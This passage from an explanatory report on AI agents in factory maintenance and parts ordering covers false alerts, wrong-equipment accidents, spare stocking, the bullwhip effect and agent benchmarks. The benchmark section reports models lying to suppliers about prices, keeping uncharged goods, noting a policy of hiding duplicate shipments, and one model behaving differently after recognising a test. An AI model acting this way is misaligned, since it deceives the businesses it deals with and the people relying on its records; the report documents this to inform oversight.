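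These shares don't apply directly to a factory's bearings. Nowlan and Heap found that simple parts subject to metal fatigue or mechanical wear often do wear out with age, and a ball bearing is such a part. A whole production machine, with its motors, wiring and electronics, is more like the complex items that showed no clear wear-out age.

Even when the risk of failure rises with age, frequent overhauls may prevent few failures. Nowlan and Heap calculated the effect of age limits on a Boeing 737 engine. With a compulsory shop visit at 1,000 hours, 30.8% of engines failed before reaching the limit and the average engine ran for 838 hours, which gives 0.37 failures per 1,000 hours. With a limit of 2,000 hours, the average run rose to 1,393 hours and the failure rate to 0.42. Engines with the shorter limit failed about 12% less often but went to the shop 66% more often.

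Later military data suggest the same. Cohen's *Aircraft Planned Inspection Policies* (1972) reported that data on several US Air Force aircraft suggested some inspection intervals could safely be longer. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* found no relationship between age and reliability for most of the components it analysed. It counted a component as wearing out only if its failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least 10% of the variation. A component with few recorded failures could miss the second criterion just because its data were noisy. Neither analysis measured how many failures maintenance itself caused.

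Predictive maintenance partly addresses this problem because technicians open a machine based on its condition instead of its age. A false alert removes that advantage. In the earlier example with 1,000 machines, 49 of the 67 alerts were false. If technicians act on all 67 and prevent 90% of the 18 real failures, they avoid about 16 breakdowns. That gain would be canceled if 24% of the jobs caused a breakdown. If only 0.5% of the machines were due to fail, the same model would trigger about 54 jobs that prevent four breakdowns, and the gain would be canceled if 7.5% of the jobs caused one.

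Needless repairs will seldom cause more breakdowns than useful repairs prevent, unless failures are very rare or the repairs are done badly. But technicians face the hazards of a repair even when the alert that prompted it was wrong.

A plant can estimate its rate of maintenance-induced failures with a plot like Waddington's. Suppose technicians replace 500 bearings in a year and nine of the repaired machines fail within a month, when the plant's usual failure rate would give four. The five extra failures suggest that 1% of the replacements caused a failure. With so few failures, however, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 2.6%. Over that range, the cost formula used earlier for the fan gives a threshold for replacing the bearing of about 4.5% to 7.3%.

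Such a comparison is fair only if the repaired machines were otherwise like the rest. An agent selects machines that look unhealthy, so some of the extra failures may come from old faults that the technician didn't find. A bad repair can also lead to more repairs. If a technician misaligns a shaft, it vibrates, the model raises an alert, and the agent schedules another repair. In the records, the machine could seem unreliable and the repairs could seem to be preventing its failure.

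### The right job on the wrong machine

On 10 October 2024, contract workers at the PEMEX Deer Park refinery in Texas opened the wrong pipe and released about 27,000 pounds of hydrogen sulfide, a highly poisonous gas. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, reconstructs how it happened in *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026).

The refinery had two identical sets of equipment side by side. Operators had shut down and emptied one for maintenance, while the other kept running. The workers had to open 15 flanges (bolted pipe joints) on the empty set and remove the metal plates that blocked the pipes. Operators had hung numbered tags on 14 of the plates. The 15th was hard to reach, so they hung its tag on a railing above it.

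Two workers who came to open that flange didn't see the tag. They looked for a red locking device like those they knew from their previous job in a neighbouring unit. They found one on the running set's pipe, 5 feet from the correct flange, and began to remove the bolts. At 4:23 p.m. the flange burst open. The gas killed one of the two workers, who collapsed on his way out, and a contractor about 250 feet downwind.

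Several other clues could have corrected the mistake, but each was missing or misleading. Neither pipe had a label. The operator's sketch for the crew showed the last flange next to one that was several yards away. Workers had drawn a circled X on the correct flange when they installed the plate, but nobody had to erase such marks after a job, so a mark could be left over from earlier work. The Board quotes the safety engineer Trevor Kletz, who warned that describing equipment, pointing it out or even showing it to a worker is not enough.

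The permit named the right equipment, but the error came at the next step, when a worker had to match an entry on a list with the pipe in front of him. The accident is therefore evidence that a correct instruction can still lead to work on the wrong equipment. It happened at a refinery rather than a factory and involved no AI agent, and it provides no evidence of how often software writes incorrect instructions.

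The Board describes two more cases from 2025. At PBF Energy's refinery in Martinez, California, contractors who didn't know the site's tagging practice opened the wrong flange, which was on a live line. More than 50,000 gallons of hydrocarbons escaped, and the resulting fire lasted three days. At Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, the permit told workers to replace a pressure-relief part called RD-217N, but operators had emptied and tagged the piping around its twin, RD-217S. The workers followed the permit to the live pipe, and about 8,000 pounds of chlorine escaped. The release seriously injured one employee and caused about $23 million in damage.

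Together, these cases show when a mix-up becomes dangerous. The table applies them to the two fans from the earlier example, the failing supply fan F-0312 and the healthy exhaust fan F-0321.

| Work order names | Operators switch off | Technician opens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-0312 (correct) | F-0312 | F-0321 | Live fan opened, as at Deer Park and Martinez |
| F-0312 (correct) | F-0321 | F-0312 | Live fan opened, as at Olin |
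| F-0321 (wrong) | F-0321 | F-0321 | Healthy fan opened safely, failing fan keeps running |
| F-0321 (wrong) | F-0312 | F-0321 | Live fan opened |

If an agent writes the wrong identifier and everyone follows it, the technician wastes her time on a machine that is safely off. Injury becomes likely when two people identify the machine in different ways. In the last row, an operator who has heard the supply fan rattle switches it off without telling the technician, who goes to the machine named in the work order while it is still on. If he had told her which machine was rattling, they would have caught the agent's error. A plant that lets an agent write work orders therefore needs a rule that anyone who finds a wrong identifier stops the job and has the order corrected.

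An agent can also make a mismatch more likely by changing an order after operators have prepared the machine. If it corrects the machine number from F-0321 to F-0312 at noon, the technician may read the new version while the locks are still on F-0321. Blocking changes to the machine number once preparation starts would prevent this, but an order with the wrong number would then have to be cancelled and started again.

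After the accident, PEMEX required operators to hang the tag directly on the plate and the worker doing the job to sign it before starting. The Board supports such marking with figures from hospitals, where surgeons sometimes operate on the wrong side or the wrong patient. Organisations that adopted a set of checks reduced the number of cases with an identifiable risk of such errors by 46% at scheduling, 63% in the area where patients wait and 51% in the operating room. These figures count cases at risk, not wrong operations, and come from organisations that took part in a study. The reduction at scheduling is still relevant here because scheduling is one of the steps a maintenance agent takes over.

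According to the Board, releases caused by opening the wrong equipment occur regularly in refining and chemical processing. It gives no rate, and calculating one would require knowing how many times workers opened the right equipment.

### A machine that is not safely off

The Deer Park workers also misunderstood the state of the equipment. They had spent the previous days in a neighbouring unit where operators had shut down, emptied and isolated everything. When they moved to the new job, they didn't realise they were in a different unit or that part of it was running. The position of a metal plate in the live pipe showed that it was open. The surviving worker read such plates correctly when investigators showed him photographs, but on the day he wasn't looking for this because he thought all the pipes were empty.

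The permit added to the confusion by combining jobs with different hazards. Workers needed only filter masks for 13 of the 15 flanges. The last two could release hydrogen sulfide, so the workers needed air from a hose, and the permit required an operator to be present. The operator watched most of the early work, then left for other duties and later went home at the end of his shift. The foreman believed he had verbal permission to continue. The Board concluded that with a separate permit for the two dangerous flanges, an operator would probably have been there and chosen the right flange.

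Scheduling software could produce similar conditions without any wrong prediction. Grouping 15 similar jobs saves time, and sending a free crew to the next unit keeps the crew busy. If the agent's data describe only location, skills and duration, it cannot account for the last two jobs being much more dangerous or the crew being new to the area. A plant can prevent this by recording the hazards of each job and forbidding the agent to combine jobs that need different protection.

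The Piper Alpha disaster followed a different error about a machine's state. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed this North Sea oil platform, killing 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history*.

The platform had two parallel pumps for condensate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons. That day, workers took the safety valve off pump A for recertification while pump B kept running. The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) adds that pump A was also due for a general overhaul, which had not started. A member of parliament told the House of Commons that Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, believed the night staff then tried to restart a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing (Hansard, 1990).

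A plate covered the opening where the valve had been, but it wasn't tight. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, the inquiry thought it most likely that as little as 30 kg of condensate escaped there in thirty seconds and caused the first explosion. The inquiry could not be certain because little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived.

The Piper Alpha accident is an example of people restarting a machine without knowing that one of its maintenance jobs is unfinished. It happened on an offshore platform, not in a factory, and here too no AI agent was involved.

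A maintenance agent could put workers at risk by cancelling a repair, even if cancelling is the right decision for the part concerned. Suppose a fan has one work order for a new bearing and another for a damaged guard, the metal cover that keeps hands away from the blades. On Monday a technician removes the guard and sends it to the workshop. On Tuesday the predicted risk of bearing failure drops from 6% to 5%, and the agent cancels the bearing job. If the production software treats that cancellation as a sign that the fan is available, it may start the fan with the blades exposed.

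The plant can avoid this by keeping one status for the whole machine and changing it to "ready" only after a person has checked every open job. Software should never treat a cancelled or missing work order as evidence that a machine is complete. A technician's own lock on the power switch gives stronger protection while she is at the fan, but in this example she removed it when she left and took the guard with her.

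A machine can still be dangerous to touch when its motor is off. A draught in the duct can turn a fan's blades, and a raised part can fall. The live pipe at Deer Park held gas at only about 15 pounds per square inch above the surrounding air, roughly half the pressure in a car tyre, but about 90% of the gas was hydrogen sulfide, which is poisonous. A system that monitors only the motor's current would not detect these hazards.

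### Why an agent's part in an accident may go unrecorded

Official records might not show that an accident began with an agent's decision. The Chemical Safety Board attributed the Deer Park accident to workers opening the wrong equipment and the refinery having no effective way to identify the right equipment. The Board could have stated the same cause if software had written the list of flanges. Investigators would have to ask separately who or what wrote the list.

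Many cases would never reach such an investigator, because the Board deals with accidental chemical releases that kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial property damage. A seized fan in an appliance factory doesn't qualify. The technician who repairs it may write "bearing seized" in the maintenance system and close the job. If the agent works through a planner's account, its work orders may carry the planner's name. There may be no work order at all for a repair the agent decided against.

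Even complete records don't always show whether the agent made an error. A wrong identifier is easy to trace because the work order and the alert name different fans. It is much harder to prove that a predicted probability was wrong, since one failed fan doesn't show that a predicted risk of 3% was too low.

A low number of agent-related cases in accident databases would therefore be weak evidence that agents cause little harm. To make such cases visible, a plant would have to record the probability behind each alert, every work order the agent created, changed or cancelled, and the name of anyone who approved it. It would also need to keep the alerts on which the agent took no action, because these leave no work order through which a missed repair could be traced.

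## How a wrong alert becomes a wrong parts order

A false alert can send a technician to a healthy machine and can use up the spare part that another machine needs. That risk depends on whether the plant orders parts when stock is low or when software predicts a failure.

### Ordering from a stock count

The older method uses a reorder point, the stock level at which a plant orders more of a part. This level equals the expected demand during the lead time plus a safety stock in case demand is higher. If a plant uses two standard bearings a week and delivery takes six weeks, it will use about 12 while it waits. With a safety stock of six, it reorders when 18 are left. If the bearings fail independently of each other, those 18 will last the six weeks about 96% of the time.

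The count has to include bearings already on order and exclude those reserved for other jobs. Software that counted only the bearings on the shelf would order at 18, order again when the count fell to 17 a few days later, and keep ordering until the first delivery arrived.

The calculation works less well for parts that a plant rarely needs. Suppose 40 identical fans use a special bearing and the plant needs two a year. Expected demand over six weeks is 2 × 6/52, or 0.23 bearings, and the plant can only stock whole ones. If the plant keeps one bearing and reorders after each use, a technician who needs one will find the shelf empty about 21% of the time. If the plant keeps two, this falls to about 2%.

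Those percentages assume that the plant knows its rate of use, which is hard to estimate from so few events. If a plant used ten bearings in five years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one to nearly four a year. A moving average makes a poor forecast because it jumps after each use and falls to zero in quiet periods. In 1972 J. D. Croston proposed estimating the size of each request and the time between requests separately. This makes the forecast steadier but can't predict the month of the next request. Demand can also come in clusters, for example when a planned overhaul covers ten fans or a whole batch of bearings has the same defect.

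If an alert correctly identified a failing fan seven weeks in advance, the plant could order the bearing then instead of keeping one in stock. It would still need a spare on the shelf if the lead time were longer than the warning. Researchers have studied maintenance timing and spare-part stocking together for years. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018), for example, combines the two decisions.

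The two methods also differ in how many bearings an error can cause a plant to order. A plant that orders special bearings only to replace those it uses will order at most two, because it stocks two spares, while an ordering agent that responds to alerts may order one for every fan.

### Forty alerts and two spare bearings

Suppose a faulty model update raises alerts on all 40 fans at once. Thirty-nine are healthy, but the bearing in fan 23 is wearing out and will seize in 22 days. A new bearing costs $800 and takes six weeks to arrive, or three weeks as a rush order.

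| Day | What happens | Unreserved spares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent creates 40 work orders, reserves the two spares for fans 7 and 31, and places a rush order for 38 more | 0 |
| 1 | Technicians replace the healthy bearings in fans 7 and 31 | 0 |
| 2 | An engineer restores the old model, the 39 false alerts disappear, and the agent cancels the whole rush order | 0 |
| 3 | The old model still flags fan 23, so the agent places a rush order for three bearings, one for the fan and two for the shelf | 0 |
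| 22 | Fan 23 seizes | 0 |
| 24 | The three bearings arrive | 2 |

With the old model, only fan 23 would have had an alert, and it would have received a bearing on the first day. The update made all 40 fans look equally urgent, so fan 23 had a 2-in-40 chance of getting one of the spares.

The cancellation did further harm because the first rush order would have arrived on day 21, one day before the bearing seized. If the agent had reduced that order from 38 bearings to three, fan 23 could have had a new bearing in time. Instead, the agent cancelled the whole order and started again, which lost three days. An agent should therefore check which jobs still need a part before it cancels an order.

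Using the earlier cost figures for a fan, the two needless replacements cost $10,000, including the risk that the work itself causes a failure. A 15% cancellation fee adds $4,560, and the seized fan costs $100,000. Only the fee would appear in the purchasing records. If the engineer had found the fault after the supplier shipped the order, the plant would have owned 38 bearings, a 19-year supply at its normal rate of use. The grease in sealed bearings ages in storage, so many of them would have become unusable before the plant needed them.

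A simple check could have stopped the order. With two failures a year across all 40 fans, the plant should expect about 0.16 failures in 30 days, so 40 simultaneous alerts almost certainly mean something is wrong with the model or its data. The software could freeze reservations for a part whenever it receives requests for more than, say, three machines in a week. A technician with a handheld vibration meter could then find the fan that needs the bearing most.

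### Why shared errors do not average out

Two spare bearings are enough for 40 fans only because the fans rarely fail together. A model that monitors all the fans can wrongly flag every one at once, creating demand for 40 bearings even though the fans still fail independently.

Suppose a plant has 40 healthy fans, each with a 5% chance of a false alert each month. If the errors are independent, the plant gets two false alerts a month on average, and five or more in only about one month in twenty. If the errors all come from the same faulty updates, the plant gets none in 19 months out of 20 and 40 in the other month, which still averages two a month. A vendor could truthfully report the same 5% rate in both cases, but a few extra bearings would be enough only in the first.

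For n machines, each with a probability f of a false alert, the variance of the number of false alerts is

n × f × (1 − f) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two machines. For 40 fans and independent errors, the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 1.4 alerts. A correlation of just 0.1 raises it to 3.1, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 8.7. With independent errors, the standard deviation grows more slowly than the number of machines, so a large plant can hold proportionally less safety stock. When all the errors are shared, the standard deviation grows as fast as the number of machines and this advantage disappears.

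Errors shared by many companies can also reach their suppliers, where orders from several plants add up.

### Mistakes in the order itself

Even after a correct alert, an agent can order the wrong thing, order it twice or lose track of it.

| Mistake | How it can happen | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong part number | The agent chooses a similar bearing from the catalogue | Accept only numbers on that machine's parts list |
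| Wrong quantity | The agent needs ten bearings and orders ten boxes of ten | Convert the units, and compare the total with the number the job requires |
| Duplicate order | The supplier's confirmation gets lost and the agent orders again | Give each request a unique number and reuse it for every retry |
| Order assumed delivered | The agent treats the promised delivery date as proof of arrival | Add parts to stock only when storeroom staff scan them |
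| Outstanding order ignored | The agent counts only the parts on the shelf | Add parts on order and subtract reservations before ordering |

A wrong part may still fit. Bearings numbered 6309 and 6309 C3 have the same outer dimensions, but the C3 version has more space between the balls and the rings to allow for expansion. A technician can install the standard 6309 in a hot-running motor that needs the C3, and the bearing may then overheat and fail early. Checking the order against the machine's parts list would catch this, unless someone replaced the motor and never updated the list. The check also wouldn't catch an order for the wrong machine, because the part would match that machine's list.

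Duplicate orders arise when a confirmation goes missing and the agent can't tell whether the supplier never received the order or booked it and only the reply was lost. If the agent resends the order with the same request number, the supplier's system can match it to the original and return the first confirmation instead of booking a second order. Ordinary software should create the number before the first attempt, because a language model that rewrites the request might also generate a new one. This method can't detect two separate requests for the same repair, such as when vibration and temperature alerts each create a work order. To catch those, the software has to check for an open order for the same machine and part.

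An agent can also stop a working production line by relying on a promised delivery date. If it schedules a bearing replacement for Tuesday because the supplier promised delivery on Monday, a technician may take the fan apart before anyone discovers that the bearing hasn't arrived. A storeroom scan is better evidence than a delivery date, but it confirms only that a package with that label arrived, so someone still has to check the part inside.

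### How language-model agents manage stock over months

No published long-run test has had language-model agents order factory spares based on failure predictions. The closest evidence comes from simulated vending machines. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order by e-mail, wait several days for delivery and direct a second agent that restocked the machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses.

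Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, while one person who tried the task for five hours reached $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed its orders had arrived and failed to stock the machine. Even in its most profitable run, it ordered new products when the machine ran low, although it had stock in storage. These are the last two errors in the table above. The breakdowns did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone might not prevent them.

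Current models earn much more in a harder version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Agents run the business for a simulated year in which deliveries can be late, suppliers can go bankrupt and some suppliers try to cheat. The score is the final bank balance, and GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much, though no person has earned that amount in the test.

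An agent can score well and still keep dishonest records. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol earned an average of $14,428, the second highest, but kept goods that suppliers had not charged it for. Grok 4.7 earned $10,537 and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. All three models named in the title lied to suppliers about prices. A plant would therefore be unwise to rely on an ordering agent's record of what has arrived. Storeroom staff can record deliveries independently, and accounting software can compare each order with its delivery record and invoice.

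*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, compares agents with an ordinary stock-control rule. Each agent ran 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Orders took three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. The rule estimated demand from the previous 30 days and accounted for delivery times, current stock and outstanding orders.

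| Manager | Final net assets, thousand yuan | Average share of shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% |
| Stock rule | 211 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% |

All three runs with GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule, and none of the 12 runs with the other models did. In this simulator, fuller machines attract more customers, so some of GPT-6.1 Sol's lead probably comes from keeping more products on display rather than from better ordering, an advantage a factory wouldn't get from a fuller storeroom.

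The errors that Shi and colleagues found in the runs would matter in a factory too. In one run, Kimi K3 had the warehouse's total stock count, 4,701 units, and requested 49 transfers to restock seven sites. The simulator rejected all of them because the warehouse didn't have enough of the requested products. A storeroom with 4,701 parts can likewise lack the bearing that a fan needs. In another run, Kimi K3 kept ordering the same bundle of 21 products. It bought 80 more units of one product when 2,158 were already in the warehouse and none had sold for weeks.

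GLM-5.3-Flash requested four units for each of four sites when only three units remained, then corrected itself by sending those three to one site. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests. Plant staff who saw only the corrections might conclude that the agent had learned from its mistake. Shi and colleagues present these as examples and don't estimate how often such errors occur.

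Real shops give weaker evidence because they have no control group. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents choosing products and suppliers for seven real vending machines, with people available to help with ordering and physical tasks. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where Andon Labs gave an agent $100,000 and a credit card. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says the agent ordered too many kinds of scented candles and the shop had lost about $13,000. The candles can't explain much of that loss, since the rent alone is $7,500 a month.

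An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, says that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. The model suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap, placed only small orders, missed bulk prices and finished 12th. In a real plant, it might order more boldly or less carefully.

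Retail also differs from maintenance in ways that affect the results. A vending machine sells something almost every day, so an agent soon learns whether it ordered well, while it gets two observations a year for the special fan bearing. A customer may buy a different drink, but the fan needs one particular bearing. AutoVend also values unsold goods at their full purchase price until they expire, so overstocking costs the agent little beyond storage fees. Doing well in these tests shows that an agent can keep track of frequent orders for months, but the tests don't cover rarely used spares with a six-week lead time.

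### What happens to the machine

When the bearing for fan 23 isn't available, the plant can stop the fan, keep it running, take a bearing from another fan or fit a substitute. Stopping the fan is safest for the bearing but may halt the line. Accidents and records from railways and aviation, none of which involved an AI agent, show what can go wrong with the other three choices.

A worn part can stay in service even after its replacement has arrived. On 17 October 2000, a cracked rail broke under an express train at Hatfield in England, and four people died. Engineers had known for months that the rail needed replacing, and new rail already lay beside the track. Trains kept running at full speed because nobody had imposed a lower limit. An ordering agent could close its task as soon as the new part arrived, so the plant needs a separate record of whether the old part is still in use. If the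 wait to install the new part is long, the plant may be able to run the machine more slowly and check it more often.

Taking a part from another machine, which maintenance crews call cannibalization, doubles much of the work. Technicians have to remove the part from the donor machine, fit it to the broken one and later repair the donor. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2001 that the Navy and Air Force had done this about 850,000 times in five years, which took about 5.3 million extra maintenance hours, or roughly six hours each time. The practice suits electronic boxes better than bearings, which removal can damage. If nobody records the swap, a maintenance agent will also keep attributing the old part's running hours to the wrong machine.

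A shortage can also lead someone to choose an unsuitable substitute. On 10 June 1990, a cockpit windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet, and the captain was partly sucked out but survived. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that 84 of the 90 bolts in the newly fitted windscreen were too narrow and the other six were too short. The maintenance manager wanted to replace the old bolts with the same type, but the main store had only a few, so he went to another store and matched the bolts by eye. A storekeeper had told him the correct part number, and the parts catalogue also listed it. An agent that searches for a part with similar dimensions could make the same mistake. Checking the part against the machine's parts list would prevent it.

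Counterfeits are harder to detect because the part number and paperwork may look right. In 1989 a Norwegian charter plane lost its tail over the sea near Denmark, and all 55 people on board died. Investigators found that counterfeit bolts and sleeves, weaker than the genuine ones, had contributed to the accident. In 2023 airlines removed engine parts that a London dealer, AOG Technics, had sold with forged certificates. The fraud was discovered after staff at a Portuguese airline asked the manufacturer about a part that looked older than its documents indicated.

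An agent that can't get a part from its usual supplier might turn to an unfamiliar dealer who promises delivery in two days. A plant can limit the agent to approved suppliers and have staff confirm certificates with the manufacturer, using contact details that did not come from the dealer. For the fan, a technician can also measure the new bearing and check its markings before removing the old one. If the new bearing is wrong, the worn fan still runs, and the plant can decide how long to keep using it.

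## How ordering errors grow across suppliers

Suppose a faulty model update causes a plant that normally buys two special bearings a year to place a rush order for 38. The distributor can't see the cause. If it takes the order as a sign of growing demand, it will order more than 38 from the manufacturer, to fill the order and raise its own stock. The manufacturer may make the same mistake and buy extra steel.

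This growth in order swings from each company to its supplier is called the bullwhip effect. The name comes from executives at Procter & Gamble, according to *The Bullwhip Effect* by Chen, Drezner and colleagues. Consumers bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders to wholesalers fluctuated a lot, and wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble fluctuated even more. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) points out that these swings can mislead suppliers, who plan production and stock from the orders they receive.

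The effect has five main causes:

- **Forecasts:** A company that raises its forecast after a busy week also orders extra stock to match, and it cuts back after a quiet week.
- **Lead times:** The longer the delivery takes, the more weeks the stock has to cover, so a change in the forecast has a larger effect on the order.
- **Batches:** A plant that uses one bearing a week but orders 13 each quarter turns steady demand into spikes.
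- **Shortages:** Buyers who expect a supplier to ration a part ask for more than they need.
- **Price changes:** Buyers stock up during a discount and then stop ordering for a while.

A faulty prediction model adds another cause, as in the case of the 38 bearings.

### How a forecast amplifies demand

*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) calculated how much forecasting and lead times add to the variability of orders. In its model, a company orders every week to bring its stock, including parts already on order, up to a target. In the simplest case, the target is L times the average weekly demand over the last p weeks, where L is the number of weeks the stock has to cover. L is the lead time plus one week, because the company can order again only a week later.

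Suppose L is 4, p is 8, and demand in one week is 10 bearings above normal. The company has to replace the 10 extra bearings it sold. Its eight-week average also rises by 1.25, which raises the target by 4 × 1.25 = 5, so it orders 15 extra bearings. Eight weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 5, and the company orders 5 fewer bearings than usual.

Each order therefore equals 1 + L/p times the latest week's demand, minus L/p times the demand from p weeks before. If demand in different weeks is independent, the variance of the orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of demand. Multiplying this out gives the formula of Chen, Drezner and colleagues:

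order variance / demand variance ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The two sides are equal if the company holds no safety stock. The ratio can be higher if the company also adjusts a safety stock to recent swings in demand. *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (Michna, 2014) leaves out that adjustment and obtains the same expression as an exact value.

With L = 4 and p = 8, the minimum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the company's supplier sees only these orders and follows the same rule, the variance of the supplier's orders is at least 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times the variance of the original demand. Tracing each week's demand through both companies, without safety stock, gives about 7.4 times, which is higher than 6.25 because the orders that reach the supplier are not independent from week to week.

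Sharing customer demand data reduces the growth in order swings. Simchi-Levi's lecture slides, *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, show that if every company forecasts from customers' actual demand, the combined ratio depends on the sum of the companies' L values rather than the product of their individual ratios. For two companies, the ratio falls from at least 6.25 to 5, and for four, from at least 39 to 13. The swings still grow because each company adjusts its target whenever the forecast changes.

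The formula assumes that average demand stays constant, that weekly demand is independent and symmetrically distributed, that the lead time is fixed, and that a company can return surplus stock for free. A distributor's weekly sales of a common bearing might roughly meet these assumptions, apart from the free returns. Demand for a special bearing that one plant needs twice a year doesn't fit them, because it is zero in most weeks. Averaging over 26 weeks instead of eight would lower the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.4, but the company would be slower to notice a real change in demand. A company that never changes its target reorders what it sold, so its orders vary no more than its sales.

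If the distributor follows this rule and counts the 38 bearings as ordinary demand, it orders 57 more than usual from the manufacturer, which orders material for about 86 extra bearings. Eight weeks later, the distributor orders 19 fewer bearings than usual, and the manufacturer orders material for 57 fewer. None of this happens if the plant cancels before the distributor places its weekly order, but if it cancels afterwards, the distributor may own 57 bearings that nobody wants.

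A plant could reduce the damage by labeling orders that are based on predictions, so that the distributor can fill them without raising its forecast. Labeling these orders matters most when many plants use the same prediction software, because one faulty update could make them all order in the same week.

### Duplicate orders at Cisco

In 2001 the network equipment maker Cisco wrote off $2.25 billion worth of goods, according to CFO, a business magazine. Cisco had systems that gave managers real-time data on its business. But as MHL News recounts, customers and resellers tired of long waits had begun to order the same products from several distributors. Cisco stockpiled components, hired workers and helped its contract manufacturers buy more parts. Then customers cancelled the duplicate orders, new orders did not arrive, and the backlog disappeared.

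Duplicate orders were only part of the cause. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that large customers such as Sprint and WorldCom had cut their spending and some smaller carriers had gone bankrupt, while Cisco's chief executive remained convinced that demand would keep rising. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much of the loss came from duplicates.

An ordering agent could send such duplicates much faster than a person. If the usual distributor quotes six weeks for a bearing, the agent might also order from three others within a minute and plan to cancel the slower orders. The bearing manufacturer then receives four orders, though the buyer needs only one bearing. A unique request number doesn't prevent this, because each distributor checks it only against its own records.

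MIT Sloan Management Review suggests that in a shortage, suppliers should divide their stock according to past sales instead of current orders, and make their return policies less generous. Both measures discourage exaggerated orders. They would also hurt a plant with a real emergency, because if it bought only two bearings last year, it could claim very few of those available.

### Language-model agents in the Beer Game

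Researchers have studied the bullwhip effect since the 1960s with the Beer Game, a simulation in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three players order cases of beer from the next company up the chain, and the factory player decides how much to brew. Players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after that.

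That single change is enough to cause large swings. When a wholesaler runs short of beer, he orders more, but nothing arrives for several weeks. If he ignores the beer already on its way, he orders the missing cases again each week. Once all the deliveries arrive, he stops ordering, so the distributor sees demand surge and then collapse.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language-model agents. Each agent received figures for its own stock, backlog, incoming order and recent deliveries, and replied with the number of cases to order. An order took one week to reach the supplier and the delivery took two more. Storing a case cost $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer cost $1.

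The team ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model and the same customer demand. The table shows the total cost for all four companies. Variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Model | Mean cost | Worst run | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice as much as its average run, although only the agents' choices differed between runs. A company that tried such a system only once could easily misjudge it.

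Long and colleagues report that their best configuration cut costs by up to 80% compared with student teams at Georgia Tech. In the 20-week games compared, 11 student teams spent $3,207 on average and the best agents spent $652. Those agents had a spending cap and could see current customer demand. The paper's text credits the result to Qwen-3 4B, but its detailed results list an older model, Qwen2.5 3B.

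A few very bad games dominate the students' average cost. The median student team spent $1,735, less than the average for GPT-5 mini ($2,142) or Llama 4 Maverick ($2,080) without a cap or shared data. The best agents spent 62% less than the median team. The researchers excluded a twelfth student team as an anomaly because its costs reached $208,920. Including it would have made the students' average far higher. The agents probably gain more by avoiding very bad games than by beating a competent team.

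### When the same game produces different orders

A company's orders can differ from one run to the next even if customers buy the same amounts. The variance of a company's orders for a given week across the 30 runs measures how unstable the decision is. Long and colleagues introduced the term "agent bullwhip" for growth in this variance from a company to its supplier in the same week, or from one week to the next within the same company.

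Suppose that in week 15 of four runs, the distributor orders 6, 8, 12 and 6 cases and the factory brews 2, 8, 20 and 2. Both average 8 cases, but the variance across runs grows ninefold, from 6 for the distributor to 54 for the factory.

The ordinary bullwhip effect instead compares how much two companies' orders vary over time within a single run. If every company in a chain orders by a fixed formula, the chain can have a strong ordinary bullwhip effect but no agent bullwhip, because the same demand always produces the same orders.

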